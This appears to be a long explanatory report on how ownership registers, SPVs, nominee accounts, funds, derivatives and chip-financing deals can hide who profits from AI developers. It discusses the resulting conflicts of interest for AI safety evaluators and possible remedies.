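The Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*, defines a beneficial owner as an individual who directly or indirectly has "substantial control" over a company, or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. The definition excludes nominees, since the company has to report the person behind them. It also excludes lenders, unless they have that degree of control or ownership.

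Vance, the investor in the worked example, has only 12% of the evaluator's profits, but she directs the votes on 40% of its shares, so she would probably have met this test. Her name might still not have appeared. The Act exempts 23 kinds of organisation, including investment funds run by a bank, a broker or certain investment advisers, as long as the adviser names the fund in its own SEC filings. When an exempt fund owns part of a company, the company lists only the fund's name, which is all the evaluator's report would then have shown. Vance's holding company, a shell with two owners and no staff, would have had to name her.

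Many evaluators would not have had to file, because the Act exempts tax-exempt nonprofits and any company with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in yearly receipts and an American office. The evaluators not covered by these exemptions are mainly small start-ups.

Most of the exemptions are based on the idea that another regulator already knows who is in charge. This is partly true of funds, since a private fund's adviser has to tell the SEC who owns and controls the adviser, according to GAO. These filings are public, so a tracer should read them, but they don't name the fund's limited partners. Regulation also doesn't keep every fund honest. GAO cites a Treasury finding that advisers to private funds appeared in banks' reports of suspicious activity at twice the rate of other registered advisers.

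The public has never been able to search FinCEN's database. The Act opens it to federal agencies working on national security, intelligence or law enforcement, to state and local police with a court's permission, to certain regulators, and to banks that have the company's consent. Someone who leaks a record faces up to five years in prison, while a company owner who lies in a report faces up to two.

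### The end of domestic reporting

On 2 March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the Act against American companies and citizens. Later that month, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but they could leave out any American owners. FinCEN expected about 20,000 companies to file in the first year under the new rule, or 0.06% of the number expected under the original rule.

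FinCEN made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026 and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported. American companies had filed about 15 million reports, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. The deletion plan covers information that FinCEN receives before 11 February 2027 (Mondaq's *FinCEN Ends Corporate Transparency Act Requirement For U.S. Persons*).

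The Act itself is still law. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026 (Dickinson Wright, *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?*, 2026). Three weeks later, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion, and two county prosecutors filed a similar suit in November. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that nobody outside the government seems to know whether FinCEN has started the deletion.

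The Treasury bases its case on cost. FinCEN had estimated that the labour of filing first reports would cost $21.7 billion in the first year, or about $670 per company, and most of those companies were small and honest. The prosecutors reply that nobody can tell in advance which company will matter, so the government has to collect the names before it needs them. The states also object, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting*, that a foreign company can escape what remains of the rule by setting up an American subsidiary.

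The Treasury has a fair point about the burden of reporting, but burden alone does not justify an exemption. Before exempting a class of companies, the Treasury must find that their reports would not be "highly useful" against crime, which is difficult to believe of 99.9% of the companies Congress meant to cover. GAO recommended that the Treasury look for ways to fill the gap, and the Treasury disagreed.

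A win for the states would help evaluators only indirectly, because the database would stay closed to them. An investor that has to report its owners to the government has to find out who they are, so it can't truthfully tell an evaluator that it doesn't know.

### Delaware, New York and the Cayman Islands

The federal register no longer covers American companies, so a tracer has to fall back on state records. GAO found that most states ask a corporation to name its directors or officers but not its shareholders. A few states also require the names of some owners. Alaska requires the name of anyone who owns at least 5% of a corporation, and Kansas applies the same threshold to limited liability companies (LLCs).

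Delaware, where many American funds and start-ups register, records neither the owners nor the managers of an LLC. The agent who handles a company's official post there must keep a contact person on file and check the identity of the customer who forms the company, but that customer may be a lawyer. A limited partnership, the usual form for a private fund, names its general partner but not its limited partners in its Delaware certificate. In the worked example, the tracer found Vance through the holding company's registry entry and published accounts. If the holding company had been a Delaware LLC, neither document would have been available, and the tracer would have got no further than the company itself.

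New York's LLC Transparency Act, signed in December 2023, was going to create a public database of LLC owners, but the legislature removed public access at the governor's request (Hewitt, *NY Is First State to Mandate LLC Ownership Disclosures*). The law also adopted the federal Act's definition of a reporting company, including later changes to it, so when FinCEN exempted American companies, they fell outside New York's law too. Legislators passed a bill to fix this, but Governor Hochul vetoed it on 19 December 2025 (Sidley, *New York LLC Transparency Act Took Effect January 1, 2026* (2026)). The law now covers only LLCs formed outside the United States that are authorised to do business in New York. Those authorised before 2026 have until 31 December 2026 to file their owners' names or claim an exemption (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

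The Cayman Islands, another popular place to form funds, extended its ownership register to limited partnerships in 2024, with a threshold of 25%. A fund registered with the islands' financial regulator can appoint a licensed local firm as its contact instead of filing its owners' names. The firm must provide the ownership information when the authorities ask, so they can get it within about a day. Someone searching the register finds only the contact.

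American law doesn't fill this gap. A foreign fund registered in the United States once had to report one person who controlled it, but now it doesn't have to report anyone if everyone who controls it is American.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has the most open large register. Since 2016, companies have had to name each person who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. Anyone can search the names for free. Under the law, being a limited partner in a fund does not by itself make someone a person with significant control, so most of a fund's investors are missing from this register too.

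For years, Companies House, which runs the register, published whatever companies sent it. A 2023 law gave it powers to question and reject filings, and identity checks for directors and registered owners became compulsory on 18 November 2025, with a one-year transition for people already on the register. The checks should remove invented people, but they do much less about nominees, because the salaried manager who fronts for Vance can pass an identity check with a genuine passport.

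A 2018 EU directive required member states to open their ownership registers to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that rule in two cases about Luxembourg's register. It held that unlimited access seriously intruded on privacy by exposing people's wealth and investments to anyone who was curious, and that this went beyond what fighting money laundering strictly required. Several countries soon closed their registers to the public.

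The court accepted that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. A 2024 directive turned this into a right of access and gave member states until July 2026 to write it into national law. The regulation passed alongside it contains the 25% ownership test and the control test from the worked example. The European Commission can lower that ownership threshold, normally to 15% or less, for types of company with a higher risk of money laundering.

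The 25% figure is common because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under its Recommendation 24, countries should ensure that authorities can quickly get accurate information on who owns companies, through a register or an equally good alternative, with an ownership threshold of at most 25%. Recommendation 25 calls for the same access to information on the people behind trusts, including trustees and beneficiaries. Neither recommendation requires a public register.

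### Five owners, no names

A threshold of 25% is easy to get under. Suppose five friends each own 20% of a company that owns an evaluator:

5 × 20% = 100%

If five people each own 20% of a company, any three of them can win a vote with 60%. But none has to be named for the size of their stake, because each is below the Corporate Transparency Act's 25% threshold. Britain's threshold is slightly weaker because it covers only people with *more* than 25%, so four owners with exactly 25% each would also go unnamed. Under a rule that requires naming everyone with 5% or more, like the ones New York and Illinois wrote for private AI developers, a company would need at least 21 owners for none to be named.

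The control tests are meant to address this. If the five have agreed to vote together, British law can treat each of them as holding 100%, and the American test of substantial control could also cover them. But somebody has to admit to the agreement, and five old friends may vote together without one.

The public would see different information in their place, depending on the register. A British company would state that it has no person with significant control. An EU company would name its senior managers. The American register would have listed the chief executive, who counts as having substantial control. A careless reader could conclude from that entry that the chief executive owned the evaluator.

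### How accurate the registers are

Britain's register is the best studied because researchers can download it. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness worked with volunteer data scientists to analyse more than 10 million company and ownership records. About 335,000 companies said they had no person with significant control, and roughly 4,000 of the listed owners were under two years old. Most of those ages come from typing errors, which were possible because the I.T. systems accepted any date. The companies with no listed owner are harder to interpret, since a start-up with six equal founders can truthfully say that nobody has significant control. The study shows that nobody was checking the entries, but not what share of them were false.

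Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested firms that set up companies for clients. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for a company whose owner would stay anonymous. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. The results, published in 2014 in *Global Shell Games*, predate most ownership registers. They are still relevant to places such as Delaware that leave identity checks to an agent, because the agent earns a fee for accepting a client.

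Trusts are a separate problem. In 2023, Arun Advani and colleagues found that the public could not learn the real owners of about 70% of the 152,000 properties in England and Wales that belonged to overseas companies covered by another British register. Most of these gaps came from the law itself, often because it kept information about trusts private, so better checking would not have closed them.

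A name in a register is still a useful lead, because false filings carry penalties, but a missing name means little.

### Privacy, and who gets in

The argument for closed registers is stronger than campaigners sometimes acknowledge. Thieves, kidnappers and abusive former partners can use an open register to find out who has money and where to start looking, and nobody can withdraw a record once strangers have copied it. Closed databases can leak too. In *Joint Trades CTA Letter Jan 2026* (2026), business groups urged the Treasury to purge its records so that nobody could misuse or leak them.

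The argument for making ownership registers public is that officials don't look at most companies, and outsiders often spot what officials miss. This argument is especially strong for AI evaluators because a conflict of interest is usually not a crime, so a register that only the police can search is unlikely to reveal one. An evaluator's clients, rivals and critics are the people with a reason to look.

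Much of the privacy risk comes from details that a conflict check doesn't need. Britain publishes an owner's month and year of birth but not the day, keeps home addresses private, and lets people in danger apply to have their details hidden. A name, the size of the stake and the date would be enough to compare an evaluator's owners with a developer's.

| Register | Can a journalist search it? | Can an AI evaluator? |
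|---|---|---|
| FinCEN's database | No | No |
| New York's LLC database | No | No |
| Britain | Yes | Yes |
| EU member states | Yes, if their work is connected with fighting money laundering or related crimes | Probably not, for a conflict check |
| Cayman Islands | On similar conditions | Probably not, for a conflict check |

Under the EU's conditions, a reporter who covers financial crime could probably look up an evaluator's investor, because such reporters don't have to show a link to any particular company. A technology reporter working on a story about biased AI testing has a weaker claim to access. The evaluator itself may have no claim, even if it is about to do business with the investor. The directive admits prospective business partners only if they want to avoid a connection with money laundering or terrorist financing, whereas the evaluator wants to know whether the investor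 also owns part of OpenAI.

The evaluator does have one advantage over a reporter, because the investor wants something from it. American banks must still ask many corporate customers who their beneficial owners are when they first open an account, as Mondaq points out, even though FinCEN no longer does. An evaluator could ask for a copy of what the investor told its bank before accepting the money. The bank's form also uses a 25% threshold, so the evaluator should ask for the smaller owners as well.

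## Private shares in AI developers held through nominees, SPVs and funds

The search from the developer's side starts with its shareholder list, but while the developer is private, that list often names a middleman instead of the beneficial owner. Many people profit from OpenAI, or profited from Anthropic before it went public, without owning shares themselves. They have a stake in a company that owns shares, or a promise from someone who does. Shulga, Bobrow and Wilson cite an estimate of $120 billion for the market in second-hand shares of private companies in *SEC Focuses on Pre-IPO Secondaries Market with Two Back-to-Back Actions*.

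### Four ways to stay off the list

A **special-purpose vehicle (SPV)** is a company or partnership set up only to hold one asset. If fifty investors each put $200,000 into an SPV and it buys $10 million of a developer's shares, the SPV is the only new name on the developer's shareholder list. The SPV's manager casts any votes and decides when to sell, while the investors have only an economic interest.

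A second SPV can then buy a stake in the first. The developer's shareholder list doesn't change, because the developer's shares have not changed hands.

A **forward contract** can transfer the gain on shares without any vehicle. An employee who cannot yet sell her shares takes cash now and promises to hand over the shares, or their value, when she can. If she sells 10,000 shares this way at $40 and they are worth $90 on delivery, the buyer gains $500,000. Until delivery she remains on the shareholder list, so a tracer would conclude that she profits from a rise in the price, even though she has already sold that profit to the buyer.

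The last way to hold shares indirectly is through a nominee account, where a broker or trust company holds them in its own name for its clients. The banks that caused problems under the SEC's loan rule held shares this way. The broker knows who the clients are but normally has to keep their names confidential.

### One chain, layer by layer

Suppose a developer lets a former employee sell shares to an SPV for $100 each. The SPV's manager adds $10 and sells interests at $110 a share. A second SPV buys some of these, adds $40 and sells its own interests at $150. One of its investors is an engineer at an evaluator that tests the developer's models. Each manager also keeps 20% of its investors' profit. The developer later goes public and the share price reaches $300.

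The first SPV pays out 300 − 0.2 × (300 − 110) = $262

The second SPV pays out 262 − 0.2 × (262 − 150) = $239.60

The engineer makes $89.60 a share, less than half of the $200 she would have made by buying at $100. But the fees weaken her incentive less than this gap suggests, because she has already paid the upfront ones. She still gets 64 cents (0.8 × 0.8) for each further dollar the share price rises.

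| Party | Takes per share | Knows | Usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nothing | The first SPV's name and manager | Who invested in the first SPV |
| First SPV's manager | $10, then $38 | That the second SPV is an investor | Who invested in the second SPV |
| Second SPV's manager | $40, then $22.40 | The engineer's name and stake | Whether the first SPV really has the shares |
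| Engineer | $89.60 profit | What she paid | What the shares cost, and how many layers there are |

The developer can't warn the evaluator about the engineer, because it has never heard of her. Under AEF-1, she would not have to step aside either, because her stake is indirect.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's bans

Both companies have tried to stop this trade. Anthropic (2026) warns that any sale of its stock, or of an interest in its stock, is void without its board's approval. It does not allow SPVs to acquire its stock and advises people to assume that any indirect offer is invalid. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the warning named eight trading platforms, including Forge and Hiive. Quartz (2026) reports that Forge objected, saying it never moves private shares without the company's approval. Anthropic has since cut the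 list to one firm, but notes that removing a firm does not mean approving it.

OpenAI (2025) requires its written consent for any direct or indirect transfer of its equity. It warns that a transfer without consent may invalidate the underlying equity, so the original shareholder could lose out along with the buyer. *OpenAI Warns Investors About Robinhood's Crypto Token Launch* (Ticong, 2025) reports that, in the same month, OpenAI disowned digital tokens launched by the broker Robinhood. The tokens were meant to track OpenAI's value, and Robinhood backed them with a stake in an SPV.

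The bans have exceptions. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures raised a $750 million SPV from its own investors to buy into Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital’s playbook* in The Straits Times. Anthropic presumably approved that vehicle, or accepted it before tightening its rules. *Let it Ride or Abandon Ship?* (Dotan, Renbarger and Weber, 2025) described Anthropic's crackdown as a warning at a time when Menlo and Lightspeed, another large investor, were both using SPVs.

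A void transfer can still create a conflict of interest. The developer won't recognise the buyer as a shareholder, but the seller may honour the deal and pass on the profit. A worthless holding also creates a conflict if its owner thinks it has value. Axios suggests that many people, and perhaps some institutions, wrongly think they own Anthropic shares. They have as much reason as real shareholders to hope for a good safety report.

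The bans also make these holdings harder to find, because anyone who discloses one risks losing it. If an evaluator asks its staff only which shares they own, they can easily leave out a holding through a nominee, SPV or fund. The evaluator should instead ask about anything they expect to pay them more if a developer's value rises.

### What the fraud cases reveal

Regulators can demand bank records and contracts, so their cases are the best source on these chains. The SEC's *Complaint* (2026) against Andrew Spaventa, a New York fund promoter, covers eleven funds that raised over $74 million from more than 800 investors. One fund offered a stake in Anthropic, for which Spaventa's company paid between $32.62 and $41.53 a share. The fund's investors paid $58.50 a share, plus 20% of any future profit. Spaventa denies the allegations, according to *Boiler room raised $74 million selling retirees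 SpaceX, Anduril, Anthropic, and Perplexity* (Gerut, 2026).

The SEC alleges that Spaventa's companies obtained over 90% of his funds' holdings through other funds. The agreements that moved the holdings into his funds generally did not name the source, and he backdated some of the agreements. He also kept the original prices from his sales agents, so the agents could not have told investors what those prices were.

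Some of the funds' bank accounts listed Spaventa, the manager, as the beneficial owner, so the bank's records would have left out the people whose money it was. This is a problem for evaluators that rely on what an investor has told its bank.

Some ownership chains end in too few shares to cover the interests sold, or in none. Two of Spaventa's funds had invested through StraightPath, which raised at least $410 million and, the SEC alleges, sold interests in more shares than it had. A court sentenced StraightPath's principals in May 2026 to between eight and eleven years in prison. If a manager has oversold, investors' claims add up to more than 100% of the shares, and a tracer cannot tell which claims are valid.

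The SEC has also sued Owen Meyer, whose firm raised at least $18.5 million from nearly 100 investors. Gerut's (2026) *OpenAI, SpaceX investor funds went to strip clubs, Bloomingdale’s, and shopping* reports that the SEC accuses him of misappropriating at least $1.27 million. Six people put about $1.1 million into one of his funds in April 2024, partly to buy OpenAI shares. The SEC alleges that the OpenAI purchase had already fallen through in March and that the investors did not hear about it for about six months, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX and OpenAI Investors Allegedly Lost Millions as Adviser Spent Fund Money*. If that is true, any of the six could have honestly declared a nonexistent OpenAI stake during those months.

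These cases show that a chain can raise millions of dollars with almost no paperwork connecting the investor to the shares. They are weak evidence of how common fraud is, because honest SPVs rarely end up in court.

### The FTX stake

The terms of one large sale of Anthropic shares were made public. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had invested in 2021 and owned roughly 8% when it collapsed. A bankrupt company needs a judge's approval to sell a major asset, and its creditors can object to the price, so FTX's estate had to file the terms with the court.

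The filings list the buyers. In March 2024 about two dozen of them agreed to pay $884 million for roughly two thirds of the block, at $30 a share. The largest buyer, at about $500 million, was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which belongs to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. The trading firm Jane Street took about $100 million. Augment gives $884 million as the sum for the whole stake, but a second sale a few months later raised about $450 million more. The largest buyer in that sale was G Squared, a venture capital firm.

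The price is revealing too. Spaventa's Anthropic fund was charging $58.50 a share in the same months, almost twice what the institutions paid.

But the filings listed only the direct buyers, not the investors in G Squared's funds, and the court had no reason to track the shares after the sale. If a buyer later sold part of its holding through an SPV, the public record would still show the original buyer. If FTX had stayed solvent and sold the same shares privately, it would not have had to publish even the direct buyers' names.

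### Funds and the people behind them

Some of the limited partners whose names funds keep private have large financial interests in AI developers. Menlo owned about 1.66% of Anthropic before the listing, worth around $23 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO is a win for venture*. Menlo expected to make a few of its limited partners more than $1 billion each. An evaluator could take money from one of these partners without learning of their connection to Anthropic.

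The secrecy comes mostly from contracts. Fund agreements usually keep the investor list confidential because managers don't want rivals to approach their clients, and rich clients often don't want publicity. But public-records laws in many American states make public pension funds and state universities reveal which funds they have invested in, so a tracer can sometimes find a limited partner by searching the investor's records instead of the fund's.

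Two types of SEC filing describe a fund without naming its investors. The tracer in the worked example used one of them, Form D, which gives the number of investors and the amount raised. IPO Monitor's *Anthropic, PBC* (2026) counted 16 Form D filings from vehicles tied to Anthropic by late May. The real number of vehicles is probably higher, because funds don't have to state on the form which company's shares they will buy. For example, a search for Anthropic would miss an SPV called "Growth Opportunities 7".

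The other filing is **Form ADV**, in which an investment adviser describes its business and each private fund it manages, including the fund's size, its number of investors, and the percentages owned by non-Americans and by funds of funds (funds that invest in other funds). If funds of funds own 60% of an SPV, a tracer at least knows there are more layers of ownership to investigate.

Both forms depend on the adviser to fill them in correctly. According to Shulga and colleagues, Adit Ventures filed for about eight years under an exemption for venture capital advisers. Such advisers must buy at least 80% of their investments directly from the companies, but Adit's funds bought second-hand shares. Full registration would have brought more SEC oversight. Adit settled fraud charges in August 2026 without admitting them, and its founder rejects the allegations, according to The Business Times'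 *SEC settles charges over SpaceX, Klarna, pre-IPO share fraud*.

Funds of funds can hide large sums behind small percentages. Suppose a family owns 20% of a fund of funds that supplied 10% of the money for a $23 billion stake in a developer:

0.2 × 0.1 × $23 billion = $460 million

A family can hold an indirect stake in an AI developer by investing in a fund of funds, which in turn invests through a venture firm that holds the developer's shares. The developer knows who the venture firm is, and the venture firm knows who the fund of funds is, but only the manager of the fund of funds knows who the family is.

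**Sovereign funds** invest a state's money, so tracing their shares leads to a government rather than to an individual who keeps the profit. A tracer should record the government as the owner and look at what else it controls. For example, GIC, which belongs to Singapore's government, co-led an investment round in Anthropic in February 2026, and Asianet Newsable cites a Bloomberg figure of more than $4.5 billion for its total investment. Singapore also belongs to NAAIMES, the government testing network. Different officials run the fund and the testing, which is a safeguard, but a public evaluator in this position should still disclose the stake, as a private evaluator would. State funds also often invest through subsidiaries whose names don't identify the state, such as Abu Dhabi's ATIC Third International Investment Company.

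### Contracts that move profit or votes

Swaps can also form chains. A fund that holds 1 million shares in a developer could promise a bank all the gains on them in return for a fixed payment, and the bank could sell the same exposure to a client. The fund would keep the voting rights, while the client would receive the gains under a contract that only the client and the bank had seen.

A contract can also pay out when the developer's value falls. Someone with such a contract would welcome a damaging safety report, and a search for shareholders would not find them.

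Side agreements can also shift voting power, and a private developer can keep them undisclosed. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the 33 documents Anthropic filed for its listing include the agreements behind Amazon's ownership cap and Dario Amodei's votes on charities' shares. Counting only shares can also miss much of an investor's potential profit, as Amazon's convertible notes show. Asianet Newsable estimates that, at the top of the original price range, exchanging all the notes would have raised the value of Amazon's stake from about $150 billion to $272 billion.

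### After a developer lists

A listing shortens many of these chains, because an SPV that is free to sell can distribute shares or cash to its investors and close. When one SPV holds its stake through another, its investors have to wait for both. Most early shareholders also have to accept a lock-up, a period after the listing when they may not sell. Anthropic's lock-up was unusually loose at the start. About 315 million shares held by insiders other than the founders, worth some $26 billion, could be sold on the first day, according to Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?*.

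An employee who agreed in a forward contract to sell shares at $40 may be reluctant to deliver them if they are worth $90 when the contract comes due, and may argue that the contract was void because the board never approved it. If the buyer sues, the court file could be the first public record of the deal.

The developer's own shareholder list becomes less useful, however, because American investors mostly hold listed shares through brokers, and the list shows them all under one name, Cede & Co., the nominee of the central securities depository. An SPV investor who receives her shares and leaves them with a broker still holds them through a nominee, just a different one. She is easier to question, though, because she now has a brokerage statement that an evaluator can ask to see.

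OpenAI is still private, so its chains remain in place.

### Remedies

An evaluator can start by asking each investor for a signed certificate that lists every interest in a developer, including SPVs, forward contracts, swaps and bets that the developer's value will fall. American brokers already collect similar certificates under a rule of FINRA, their self-regulatory body. Private funds that want shares in a new listing generally have to certify that brokers and certain other insiders have no more than 10% of the fund's profits. A fund of funds relies on certificates from its own investors. The rule is based on who shares in gains and losses rather than who votes, and conflicts of interest should be measured the same way.

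Certificates are cheap. FinCEN estimates that a company's first ownership report costs about $670, which suggests that certificates from nine investors would cost an evaluator's backers around $6,000 in total. But a certificate is reliable only if the signer is well informed and honest. Meyer's investors would have been wrong about OpenAI, and a random check of declarations by PricewaterhouseCoopers partners found that most of the partners checked had left something out.

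A contractual right to look through goes further, because the investor agrees to answer questions about the people behind it and to make its own investors do the same. By law, British public companies can put similar questions to anyone they believe has an interest in their shares, and a court can freeze the votes and dividends on those shares if they get no answer. An evaluator would have to negotiate for this right, which would mean legal fees and might drive the investor away. A start-up raising $5 million can't make a sovereign fund rewrite its agreements. The right also stops at the first layer of ownership that has not signed.

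Developers are in a stronger position. Every transfer of OpenAI's shares already requires the company's consent, so it could refuse unless the buyer names the people who will profit and promises to report any changes. This would add work to each sale and still miss transfers made without seeking its consent.

Some investors have good reasons to keep their names private. They could give their names to a confidential third party, such as an accounting firm, which would compare the evaluator's investors with the developer's and publish only the size of any overlap. This is the best answer to the privacy objection, but it is expensive, because the third party would need secure systems and staff to resolve uncertain matches. Its database would also attract thieves. The third party would need to be independent of the developers, because the public would have to trust its work without seeing the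 names. It could also compare only the names it received.

If an investor refuses all of this, the evaluator can presume a conflict. It would treat any large holder as having a stake in the developer if the people behind it can't be identified, and would disclose the conflict in its reports. In the worked example, each of the eight unnamed investors could have had up to 16% of the evaluator's profits. With a threshold of 10%, the presumption would apply until the fund manager showed that no investor reached the threshold, or that any who did had no stake in the developer. An auditor could confirm this without publishing the investors' names.

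A presumption of conflict costs honest evaluators money, because some investors with nothing to hide will invest elsewhere. It also doesn't catch false names, so Vance's salaried manager would have passed as an identified owner. If the threshold were very low, almost every report would carry a presumed conflict and readers would learn to ignore it.

The remedies work better in sequence. Every investor would sign a certificate. Those with large stakes would then either name their owners publicly or use the third party, and the presumption would apply only to those who did neither. Developers would also have to take part, because the third party needs their investors' names to make the comparison.

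## Computing deals and chip-backed loans

A chip maker could earn billions of dollars from a developer's growth without owning any shares in it, and could truthfully sign a certificate saying it owns none. The same is true of a fund that lends to the developer or rents it a data centre. These ties have become more common because advanced AI needs more computing than most developers can pay for out of revenue. Company filings describe some of the deals in detail, but rarely name the people who ultimately profit.

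### AMD's warrant for OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy AI chips from AMD, and AMD gave it a **warrant**, a right to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price before a deadline. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each until October 2030. It earns this right in stages, the first after AMD delivers one gigawatt of chips (the industry measures big orders by the electricity the chips use) and the last after OpenAI has bought six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600.

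OpenAI does not even have to pay the cent, because the warrant lets it give up a few shares instead. If it had earned all 160 million and the share price was $600, it would receive:

160,000,000 × (600 − 0.01) / 600 = 159,997,333

OpenAI would give up 2,667 AMD shares and keep the rest, worth $96 billion. AMD now has about 1.64 billion shares, according to Realtid's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (2026), so OpenAI would own just under 9% of the company.

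The warrant makes a developer part-owner of its supplier. AMD gets no OpenAI shares in return and profits by selling chips. Even when a supplier owns shares in its customer, the sales can matter much more. Meta has a similar warrant and may buy up to $60 billion of AMD's chips over five years, according to Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*. AMD also put $1 billion into Meta's shares in October 2026, and its data-centre business keeps 34% of revenue as operating profit (Observer's *Lisa Su Is Giving AMD’s Biggest A.I. Customers a Stake* (2026)). At that margin, $60 billion of sales would earn AMD about $20 billion. Losing a tenth of those orders would cost it about $2 billion, twice the value of its stake in Meta. An ownership search could find only the stake.

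With Anthropic, AMD took the opposite approach and promised to invest up to $5 billion in its customer. Half of that was to buy shares alongside Anthropic's public offering. Critics call such deals circular, because some of the money a supplier invests comes back to it as orders. Business Standard also lists warrants that Cerebras issued to OpenAI, Marvell to Google and Qualcomm to Amazon.

If OpenAI stopped buying, AMD would lose the sales and OpenAI would not earn its remaining shares. OpenAI had earned none by late March 2026, according to AMD. AMD has also guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of rent on data centres that unnamed business partners lease, so, like a lender, it could lose money if those partners failed to pay.

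Both parties to the warrant are publicly known, but AMD removed the detailed vesting schedule, the conditions for using the warrant and a list of "restricted persons" from the published copy. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how many shares OpenAI will earn from its next order. OpenAI's owners would share in the gain, and there is no public list of them.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Meta is building a very large data centre called Hyperion through a joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025), which puts the cost at about $27 billion. Blue Owl specialises in **private credit**, meaning loans that investment funds and other non-bank lenders negotiate directly with borrowers.

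An SPV called Beignet Investor raised $27.3 billion for the project by selling bonds. The bonds are **lease-backed debt**, which the borrower repays from rent. Meta's rent for the campus goes through the project's companies to the bondholders, and Blue Owl's funds and Meta share what remains. *Study*, by the investment blogger findvalue23, places another company, Laidley, between Beignet and the campus.

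Meta's leases initially last only four years, with options to extend. Bisnow notes that leases on data centres this large usually run for at least ten. To reassure investors, Meta added a **residual value guarantee**, a promise to compensate the owner, up to a cap, if a tenant leaves and the property is then worth less than an agreed amount. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. Suppose the agreed value was $20 billion and the cap was $5 billion. If Meta left when the campus was worth $14 billion, it would pay $5 billion of the $6 billion shortfall, and investors would bear the other $1 billion.

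The joint venture's owners would absorb that loss first, so the bondholders would be in real danger only if the loss was very large or Meta could not pay. Since Meta makes most of its money from advertising, even a bad failure in one of its AI models might not put the rent at risk.

Meta does not count the joint venture's debt as its own. According to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this but marked it as a critical audit matter, a label for questions that required especially difficult judgement. The columnist argues that the treatment is hard to reconcile with the risk investors think they are taking. Someone looking for Meta's lenders on its balance sheet would therefore miss one of the biggest debts its AI business supports.

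### Who holds the Hyperion bonds

Meta named the asset manager PIMCO as a lender and described the others only as "select other bond investors". Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet* (2025) reports that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, or at least 11%, and that Morgan Stanley arranged the sale.

PIMCO and BlackRock mostly invest other people's money, so the interest goes to their clients, which include pension funds, insurers, and funds that sell shares to the public. The announcement and the press reports name the managers but not these clients.

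A tracer can learn a little more by searching possible holders' records for the name Beignet. American mutual funds publish their holdings every quarter, insurers list their bonds in yearly filings with state regulators, and many public pension funds have to answer records requests. Private credit funds and accounts that a manager runs for a single client generally publish nothing. The names of the limited partners in Blue Owl's funds, which own the riskier 80%, are usually private too.

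Suppose the search turned up a pension fund with 1% of a mutual fund that held $300 million of the bonds. The pension fund's interest would be $3 million, spread across thousands of teachers or nurses who will get the same pension whether or not Meta pays its rent. If the holder is an insurer, its policyholders may also have fixed payments, so mainly its shareholders gain or lose. A tracer looking for conflicts can stop at that point, because the asset manager that decides whether to buy the next bond is a more plausible source of pressure than any of the people whose money it uses.

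### Valor's chips for xAI

The AI developer xAI obtained many of its chips from Valor Equity Partners. Antonio Gracias, who founded and owns Valor, is a close friend of Elon Musk and sits on the board of SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, describes three leases that an xAI subsidiary signed with Valor between October 2025 and April 2026. SpaceX owes Valor close to $20 billion under these leases and has guaranteed the payments. Valor collected about $885 million in 2025 and another $857 million in the first two months of 2026.

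The subsidiary sold the chips to Valor and rented them back. SpaceX treats this in its accounts as a loan secured by the chips, because the subsidiary effectively kept control of them, and reports about $9 billion of debt to Valor. Roytburg infers that SpaceX wanted to keep the debt off its balance sheet and that its auditor, PwC, refused. That may be right, but the accounting treatment alone does not show who insisted on it.

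Gracias profits from both sides of the deal. High rent helps Valor as a lender but hurts it as a SpaceX shareholder, and the net effect depends on how much of SpaceX he and his funds own. Roytburg gives 7.3%, while Bloomberg's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) gives an economic stake of 4%. The higher figure probably counts only one class of shares. If Valor's side receives an extra $100 million in rent, it loses between $4 million and $7.3 million through its SpaceX shares, so it has a strong incentive to want high rent.

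Two governance experts told Roytburg that the disclosures worried them. SpaceX states that the terms of its dealings with Tesla were no less favourable than an unrelated party would have offered. It makes no such statement about Valor, and does not disclose whether Gracias took part in the board's votes on the leases. SpaceX's *S-1/A* names him as a future member of the committee that oversees executives' pay and recommends new directors.

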